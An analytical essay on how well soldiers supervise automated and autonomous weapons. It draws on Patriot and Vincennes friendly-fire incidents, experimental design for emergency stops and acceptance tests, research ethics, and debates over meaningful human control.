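The events that matter in combat can be rare. In 30 days of the Iraq invasion, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, according to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If the system had recognised every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In a test of the same system with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, hardly any of its alarms would be false.

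Participants who see many mistakes can also learn to be wary, as many of the Australian cadets did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with an unreliable AI therefore probably understate how much soldiers would rely on a reliable one. If a weapon keeps breaking down, a short demonstration could instead overstate how much soldiers would rely on it, because the demonstration may end before they lose trust in it.

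Time affects people's abilities as well as their trust. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers an Army briefing on officers who controlled Patriot batteries. They had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened. The Army's training priorities may have caused this more than the automation did, but a short experiment would not detect the decline in either case. Fatigue also takes time to build up. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who search text, images or video for long enough may tire and look only at what the AI has highlighted. Watching twelve 20-second film clips is unlikely to have that effect.

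### Orders and teams

Participants in experiments usually decide alone. In an army, training manuals and standing orders influence how much a soldier trusts a machine before he uses it. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy's Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, but the Navy had several sailors help identify an approaching aircraft even when the system could do so automatically.

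Laboratory results might therefore understate reliance on machines in a unit that trains like the Patriot crews and overstate it in one that trains like the Navy. But distrust of the machine does not necessarily make people more cautious about firing. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It told sailors to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft gave no correct reply.

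Information also passes through several people before anyone fires. Admiral William Crowe said the captain of the Vincennes never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The investigators faulted another officer for not properly checking the information he gave the captain. An experiment with one participant can show how often that person misreads a display, but not whether a colleague would catch the mistake or pass it on.

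Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study what happens when official procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm too much. For example, a researcher could form crews in which one soldier reads the display, another relays the information and a third decides. The researcher would order a random half of the crews to treat the system as reliable unless they had proof that it was wrong. Comparing the two groups would show the order's effect, and recordings would show who introduced each mistake and who could have caught it.

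### Approving a shot and stopping one

Even a realistic experiment on advice would not test the main task of someone who supervises an autonomous weapon. Patriot can either advise its operator or act autonomously under supervision, depending on its mode. The descriptions below are based on Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita.

| Patriot mode | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
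|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks an object | Decides whether it is a friend or an enemy | Nothing is fired |
| Automatic identification | Also labels it as friendly, unknown or hostile | Decides whether to engage it | Nothing is fired |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies threats and ranks them | Gives the order to engage | Nothing is fired |
| Automatic engagement | Identifies threats and fires | Can halt the engagement | The system fires |

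Most of the experiments put participants in a position similar to that of a Patriot operator in one of the middle two modes. Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in the last mode.

The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had hesitated. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. If the system had been set to fire automatically, the same hesitation would have let it launch the missile. A warning that makes people pause could prevent accidents when they must fire the weapon themselves, but do nothing or even cause harm when the weapon fires unless they stop it.

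Operators can make a semi-automatic system work much like a fully automatic one by approving whatever it proposes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. They quote a researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

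Results from advice tasks probably overstate how well people would prevent wrong shots when supervising a weapon. In the aircraft task, participants had to answer after every piece of advice, and keeping their own answer was as easy as changing it. A supervisor has to notice a problem without being asked and intervene before the weapon fires. Researchers could test this guess by giving the same soldiers both tasks.

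### What accident reports can confirm

Accident reports can confirm that a laboratory finding also holds for trained crews in war. In the experiments on shooting, people seemed to follow a machine most readily when they could not check its output. The Patriot crew could not check its system's output either. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could not see the wider picture of the aircraft around it, and its computer lacked one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft.

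The same facts make it doubtful that the crew showed automation bias. The crew had little evidence that the machine was wrong, and the British inquiry found that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita have a stronger case against the Army, which trained crews to trust the system and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

Inquiries rarely isolate a single cause. The British board listed eight groups of contributory factors, including Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles, the fault in the Tornado's equipment and the route the aircraft had to fly. The Defense Science Board wrote that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Investigators also cannot rerun the Tornado incident with a better-trained Patriot crew to see whether the outcome changes.

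Accident reports also cannot show how often soldiers trust a machine too much. Officials investigate when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, but there may be no record when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. If 100 crews faced false alarms and 2 fired, an inquiry into those two accidents could describe them in detail without revealing that such errors were uncommon.

The Army encouraged Patriot crews to trust the machine, while the Navy encouraged Aegis crews to rely on human judgement. Accidents happened under both approaches, with the crews making opposite mistakes, so neither approach prevents every disaster. The accidents do not show which approach is safer, because they took place 15 years apart, in different services and very different fights.

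Armed forces also investigate their own conduct. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memorandum that approves the findings as modified by senior officials and withdraws an administrative censure. The changes may have been justified, but researchers who use such a report should remember that it was also part of deciding who would be punished.

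### Ethical limits on realism

Researchers could make experiments more like combat, but only up to a point, because a convincing simulation of killing can distress participants, particularly soldiers who have seen people killed. Participants should know beforehand what they will see, be able to stop at any time, and have someone to talk to afterwards. Researchers may also need to exclude people who are likely to be harmed. The remaining participants may then be less troubled by killing than the average soldier, so the results could overstate how readily soldiers shoot.

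Experiments on trust often involve deception too. In the American drone experiments, participants would have had no reason to listen to the robot if researchers had told them it was guessing. Researchers can ask participants to agree in advance that they may receive misleading information, then explain the deception at the end. This explanation is especially important for soldiers, who might otherwise carry a false impression from the fake system into their work with a real one. Researchers can also avoid deception by using an AI that really makes mistakes and stating its true accuracy, but then they could not study people who misjudge that accuracy.

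A soldier may find it hard to refuse when a commander asks for volunteers. The 2020 version of US Defense Department Instruction 3216.02 forbids superiors to influence their subordinates' decisions about taking part in research, and bars them from the sessions where researchers recruit those subordinates and obtain their consent. When researchers recruit soldiers as a group for a study that carries more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsman must be present to make sure the soldiers know they can refuse.

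These rules can't remove all pressure, since soldiers may still guess what their commander wants. Voluntary participation also limits what a study can show, because soldiers who volunteer may be more interested in AI than those who decline. Researchers could ask everyone in the unit a few anonymous questions about AI before inviting them to take part, then check whether the volunteers' answers were typical.

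Secrecy makes results harder to check. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot review, but the full report is classified. An army has good reasons to hide how often its weapon misidentifies aircraft, since an enemy could exploit this. However, other researchers can't repeat an experiment if they don't know what mistakes the weapon made. A reasonable compromise would be to run the experiment on a simulated weapon with invented error rates and publish everything, including the scenarios and the anonymous data. The army could then repeat the experiment privately with the real error rates.

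### Testing whether a result transfers

Researchers can test whether a result holds outside the laboratory by using the same measure in increasingly realistic settings. For example, an army that wants to know whether a new stop control helps soldiers supervise a gun turret that shoots down drones by itself could measure, in each setting, the share of wrong engagements that soldiers stop before the turret fires.

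The work would start with field observation. Researchers would watch soldiers train with the turret and its existing control, and note which mistakes it makes and how the soldiers react. The Armaments Center did something similar when it built mistakes from its exercises into a virtual environment. In each later step, the researchers would stage one of the observed mistakes, such as the turret aiming at a friendly drone, and give soldiers the same ten seconds to stop it. The percentages here are illustrative:

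| Step | Setting | Old control | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field observation | Ordinary training with the existing turret | 50% | Not yet built |
| Laboratory | One soldier at a screen, with no other work | 75% | 90% |
| Simulator | A full crew with radio traffic, on a long shift | 60% | 77% |
| Exercise | A real turret in a mock battle, with simulated munitions | 50% | 66% |

In this example, the laboratory results greatly overstate how often soldiers would stop the turret, but the advantage of the new control stays at about 15 to 17 percentage points. The army could conclude that the new control is better without assuming that the laboratory's 90% figure would hold elsewhere. If the advantage had disappeared in the simulator, the researchers could have returned to the laboratory and added the radio traffic, the long shift and the rest of the crew one at a time to find out which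 one eliminated it.

Soldiers should take part in every step, because if the researchers tested civilians in the laboratory and soldiers in the simulator, they could not tell whether a change came from the people or the setting. The researchers also have to continue random assignment to the two controls through the exercise.

The exercise is the hardest step to do well. With 40 soldiers using each control and one staged mistake per soldier, a 16-point advantage would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 150 soldiers per control. An army could reach that number by staging the same mistake in several exercises and combining the results, but only if the researchers use the same measure each time.

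Training exercises can reveal problems that later occur in combat. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board noted that it had done the same in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that no one had properly fixed it afterward.

Researchers cannot ethically stage a wrong engagement in combat. But if the real turret automatically recorded every engagement and every use of the stop control, investigators could later identify the wrong targets and calculate the same percentage. They would have to count the mistakes that soldiers stopped in time as well as those that killed someone.

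## How results become design requirements

In the invented trials of the gun turret, soldiers on exercise stopped 66% of the turret's wrong engagements with the new control and 50% with the old one. Engineers can use this result to choose between the controls, but an army also has to decide whether 66% is good enough. It does so by writing a requirement, which states what the weapon and its users must achieve in terms that a tester can check.

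### An emergency stop, from request to test

Soldiers in the Armaments Center's survey asked for kill switches and emergency stops. A manufacturer could meet that request with a button that nobody reaches in time. Researchers and engineers would need several steps to turn the request into a more useful requirement. The example below continues the turret trials, and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | The turret's emergency stop |
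|---|---|
| Request | "Make it stoppable" |
| Hypothesis | Busy soldiers stop more wrong engagements with a button on their handset than with one in an on-screen menu |
| Experiment | In mock battles, researchers randomly assign soldiers to one control or the other. The turret aims at a friendly drone and fires ten seconds later unless they stop it |
| Measured effect | Soldiers stop 66% of wrong engagements with the handset and 50% with the menu |
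| Requirement | Trained soldiers, three hours into a shift and handling radio traffic, stop at least 80% of wrong engagements within ten seconds and no more than 1% of right ones |
| Acceptance test | 82 soldiers who had no part in the design each face one staged mistake, and at least 72 must stop the turret in time |

The 80% figure depends on how much harm the army will tolerate, so the experiment cannot supply it. Suppose the turret picks a wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 engagements and commanders will accept 2 wrong shots. Soldiers would have to stop 8 of the 10. With the handset they would stop 6.6 on average, leaving 3.4 wrong shots. Engineers could improve the control, give soldiers longer to react, or improve the turret's identification. If the turret picked only 5 wrong targets in 1,000 engagements, a stop rate of 66% would leave 1.7 wrong shots, and the handset would be good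 enough.

The limit on needless stops matters because a soldier could otherwise prevent every wrong shot by stopping every engagement. Of 1,000 engagements, 990 are correct, so stopping even 1% of those would let about 10 hostile drones through.

The requirement sets a deadline because an average can hide slow reactions. If nine soldiers stop the turret in 3 seconds and a tenth takes 13, the average is only 4 seconds, but the turret has still fired one wrong shot in ten. If the radio link takes one second and the turret needs half a second to halt, the soldier has only 8.5 of the ten seconds to react. An enemy who jams the link could prevent the soldier from stopping the turret at all, so the requirement should also state what the turret does when it loses contact with its operator. Holding fire would protect friendly drones but leave the camp undefended, so commanders should make this choice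 before engineers write the software.

Running the acceptance test with a small group of soldiers would be cheaper but would often give the wrong result. If 14 soldiers all stopped the turret in time, testers could be 95% confident that at least 80% of soldiers would do so. But a control that 90% of soldiers can use in time would have only a 23% chance of passing that test, because one slow soldier is enough to fail it. With 82 soldiers and a pass mark of 72, the same control would have about an 81% chance of passing, while one that 80% of soldiers can use in time would have less than a 5% chance. With either group size, the result holds only for mistakes like the staged one, because soldiers who recognise a friendly drone in time may not recognise a civilian aircraft.

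### What eight Dutch soldiers contributed

Researchers can also look for requirements before a machine is built. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence on a dog-shaped robot with the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. They left it unarmed because the ministry did not envisage arming such robots, so the study examines how soldiers direct and keep track of an autonomous machine, not how they stop one from shooting.

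In the scenario, an explosion has hit a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another covertly looks for the perpetrators. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, walking through it on a treadmill. A week later they returned for a workshop, where they went through the scenario step by step and discussed which values mattered and which should take priority in conflicts, such as between speed and care.

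The researchers turned several of the soldiers' comments into requirements for the next version of the design:

| What soldiers pointed out | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approving many of the robot's actions would be too much work | Limit the communication load |
| They felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing | Help soldiers keep track of the robot's location and activities |
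| The robot cannot arrest anyone, and an enemy who sees it knows that troops are coming | Keep the robot with humans |
| The robot may be too noisy for covert work | Do not use it on missions that require silence |
| Missions seldom go to plan | Let the robot determine when and how to carry out pre-planned instructions |

The first two conflict, because reports on what the robot is doing add to the communication load. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making more of the decisions in advance, which they call prior control. For example, before the mission starts, a soldier might forbid a drone to fly low over civilians, so that it does not have to request permission each time. But soldiers know less about the situation before the mission than during it, so the researchers also recommend letting them make late adjustments.

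These requirements are not yet testable. "Limit the communication load" would need a number, such as no more than two requests for approval every ten minutes, and another experiment to show that soldiers who receive two make better decisions than those who receive ten.

Eight people are enough to reveal common problems. If a problem affects a quarter of soldiers, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight will encounter it. If it affects one soldier in twenty, the chance is only 34%. But eight people are far too few to show that a safeguard works. Even if all eight had stopped a robot in time, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. The soldiers also reported how much control they felt they had, and people can feel in control of a machine they would fail to stop. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend also measuring whether people have the skill, time and information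 to make the right decision.

### Controllers, crews and override functions

In the Armaments Center's study of hand controllers, soldiers preferred one controller but destroyed targets faster with another, so a requirement based on preference would have favoured a different controller from one based on speed. According to Barth, the laboratory gave the customer both the survey answers and the test results. Cheng concluded that asking soldiers what they like is not enough. Preference still matters for a controller that soldiers use all day, because they may avoid one they dislike. It should count for much less with an emergency stop, which soldiers will rarely use but must press in time.

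The laboratory has also compared three ways of arranging a crew. According to Mezzacappa's slides, the researchers recorded each person's role, who could use which monitors, how well the crew and system performed in the scenarios, and the crew's workload. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The slides give no results. Such a study could matter for oversight because the crew member with the stop control may not have the monitor that shows the weapon's mistake. Researchers could move that monitor and see whether the crew stops more mistakes.

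In March 2025 the laboratory was planning work on override functions, on targeting displays for use when communications are delayed, and on training crew members in both gunnery and driving. Of these studies, the override work comes closest to addressing the supervision of an autonomous weapon. The work on delay is also relevant, because a soldier watching video with a two-second delay would see the weapon's mistakes two seconds late. Barth's May 2026 account of the laboratory's current work does not mention override functions.

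A small study at the University of Virginia shows that engineers may learn little from a crew experiment if the task is too easy. The US Army wanted a future fighting vehicle to need two crew members instead of four, so *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of instructions for a gunner: a human, a small humanoid robot and an automated voice. Five students, five officer trainees and four serving soldiers decided whether to fire at armed robots and drones, after being warned that the instructions might be wrong. With every source, they identified at least 98% of targets correctly and made the right decision about firing 93–97% of the time, which left little room for one source to look better than another.

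The researchers also contradict themselves about workload, giving the robot the lowest score in the abstract and the highest in a passage of the results. Two simpler observations are more useful. Participants never looked at the robot once the task began, because they were watching their targets, so designers should not count on a robot's gestures to guide a gunner. All four soldiers said they had recognised when not to shoot, but some had fired anyway, which a tester would have missed by only asking whether they understood the display.

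### Confidence figures, explanations and first decisions

In one test, Dutch soldiers trusted a drone slightly more when it stated its certainty, but they did not have to act on what it told them. A requirement for a confidence display would need two parts. First, the displayed percentage has to be accurate. About 80% of the labels that read "80%" should be right, at night and in fog as well as in daylight. Engineers can check this without soldiers, and 400 such labels in each condition would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Second, soldiers have to use the percentage, for example by holding fire more often at 60% than at 90%, which only an experiment with soldiers can establish.

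The main evidence on how explanations affect military users comes from the Israeli experiment, in which more detailed information made personnel less averse to AI recommendations. The design requirement, however, should be that explanations help soldiers catch more of the AI's mistakes, without rejecting more of its correct recommendations, in the time they will have in combat. If the requirement were only that explanations raise approval, a persuasive explanation for a wrong target would meet it.

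Another possible safeguard is to make people decide before they see the advice, as the West Point cadets did in the aircraft experiment. That experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it does not show whether the order helped. Benk and Miller tested a related safeguard, an AI that offers evidence without a recommendation, but only on civilians. No published study appears to have tested either safeguard on soldiers deciding whether to shoot.

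None of these safeguards transfers directly to an autonomous weapon. A turret that fires after ten seconds may not leave a soldier time to read an explanation, and it fires whether or not he has made a first decision. The nearest equivalent is to have him decide beforehand where the turret may fire and at what. Researchers could randomly assign half the soldiers to set these limits and give the other half the same limits ready-made, then compare how many of the turret's mistakes each group stops. Soldiers who set the limits might notice violations sooner, or they might trust their own limits too much and watch less carefully.

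### Testing people and machines together

An acceptance test that includes soldiers is an example of human-centred test and evaluation, which treats the user as part of the system. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that measuring the algorithm alone is inadequate. Many designs rely on a human to correct the machine's mistakes, but testers generally do not check whether people will, and they often fail to account for people who overrule a machine that was right. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) likewise say in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technology rather than on how it works with its operators.

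Helmer and colleagues point out that an AI with 95% reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90% if people struggle to correct its mistakes. Invented numbers show how this could happen over 1,000 decisions:

| | AI that is right 95% of the time | AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the AI | 950 | 900 |
| Right answers that soldiers overrule | 19 | 9 |
| Mistakes that soldiers correct | 5 | 70 |
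| Right decisions in the end | 936 | 961 |

A tester who examined only the software would choose the worse system. The second AI might do better because it shows the evidence behind each label, or because its mistakes are easier to spot.

Testing people is slow, however. Engineers can run an algorithm through a huge number of cases, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that most systems would be tested with tens of people at best. A test with 82 soldiers would therefore be ambitious. Simulated users could make larger tests possible, but nobody can yet validate such simulations. Testing also tends to come late in development, when changes are difficult. Boardman, a British defence scientist, adds that testers must repeat their work whenever the setting changes. If an army bought the turret for a desert camp and then moved it to a city, the first acceptance test would no longer be good evidence.

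In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a joint white paper on testing military AI, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Governments that disagree about banning autonomous weapons might still agree on how to test them. In the United States, however, the offices that oversee this testing have lost much of their capacity.

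The surveyed soldiers wanted independent test results before using an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). With so few staff, the office may have less to report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned about weapons that reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). By August 2026 the testing office had also put its public reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses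 from the reports. Soldiers with a card can still read them, but outside researchers no longer have open access.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council meant to help different parts of the military share what they learn did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter.

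Research on trust continues on a modest scale. Mezzacappa and colleagues were relying on future funding to finish interpreting their recordings of soldiers with drones and robots. British and American scientists have tested whether military medics would delegate life-or-death decisions to an AI, according to Defence Leaders. Their premise is that medics are more likely to trust an AI that thinks as they do. Even if that is true, it could be a poor design rule, because an AI that thinks like a medic may also make the same mistakes.

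### What the research should be for

The 2025 proposal for laboratory experiments had the goal of "increased lethality". The best argument for this goal is that soldiers in a war need weapons that hit the enemy first, and that a weapon they can't use properly will get some of them killed. Lethality also need not conflict with restraint. A display that helps soldiers tell enemies from everyone else lets them hit more enemies and fewer other people. Mezzacappa and colleagues themselves link the soldiers' demand for emergency stops to Directive 3000.09 and to meaningful human control, the requirement that humans understand and control a weapon well enough to be responsible for its use of force.

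The two goals conflict when a display makes soldiers readier to fire but no better at recognising the enemy. They also conflict over an emergency stop, which a researcher who measured only lethality would see mainly as slowing the weapon down. Reporting hits and wrong engagements separately would solve most of this problem, whatever the sponsor's aim.

Van Diggelen and colleagues want meaningful human control to guide design from the start. They define it as people making all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. A machine may carry out a decision a human has already made, as a guided torpedo does. Experiments can make this definition more concrete. If soldiers have ten seconds to stop a turret and mostly fail, they do not have meaningful control, even if they are listed as supervisors in a manual. Measuring control would also protect soldiers from what researchers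 call the moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a system they had no realistic chance of controlling.

Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They prefer "meaningful human command", modelled on officers who state their intent and the limits of acceptable risk, then leave subordinates to work out the details. This suits a commander with 50 drones better than a stop button for each one. But setting limits in advance is also prior control, so the two positions overlap. An officer can rely on a subordinate partly because both understand what the order means, and a machine may interpret it differently. A commander who predicts the weapon's behaviour badly does not meaningfully command it, so researchers could test for command by giving commanders 20 situations and asking them to predict whether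 the weapon would fire in each.

Other critics object to delegating killing to machines at all. *Crimes of Dispassion* draws on older warnings that replacing human labour with technology makes killing more systematic and dispassionate, and leads to more violence. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through repeated practice and will lose them if machines do the work. On this view, a better interface could do harm by making autonomous weapons seem acceptable. If a new stop control cut the turret's wrong shots from 3.4 to 2 per 1,000 engagements, but reassured the army enough to use the turret five times as often, the turret would fire 10 wrong shots for every 3.4 it fired before.

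Designers can reply that armies already use weapons that fire by themselves, such as Patriot in automatic mode, and that leaving soldiers with poor controls would not make those weapons disappear. Van Diggelen and colleagues also argue that a complete ban could expose soldiers to danger that a robot might have faced instead, and that it would be hard to enforce because inspectors can't detect meaningful human control in a weapon the way they can detect a banned chemical. They would instead restrict autonomous weapons to suitable settings. The Goalkeeper gun, for example, fires automatically at fast missiles over open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They concede that no setting would be morally acceptable for some systems, which amounts to banning those systems.

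This reply answers the worry about increased use better than it answers the objection in principle. An army could limit how often and where it uses the turret, and researchers could follow soldiers for years to see whether their moral judgement declines. Such a study would be valuable because *Conscientious Centaurs* describes research on the moral and psychological effects on users as sparse. If soldiers stopped fewer than 80% of the turret's mistakes in a city whichever control they used, the army would have a good reason to keep it out of cities. But someone who believes that a machine should never select a person to kill would not change their mind even if soldiers stopped 99% of the mistakes.
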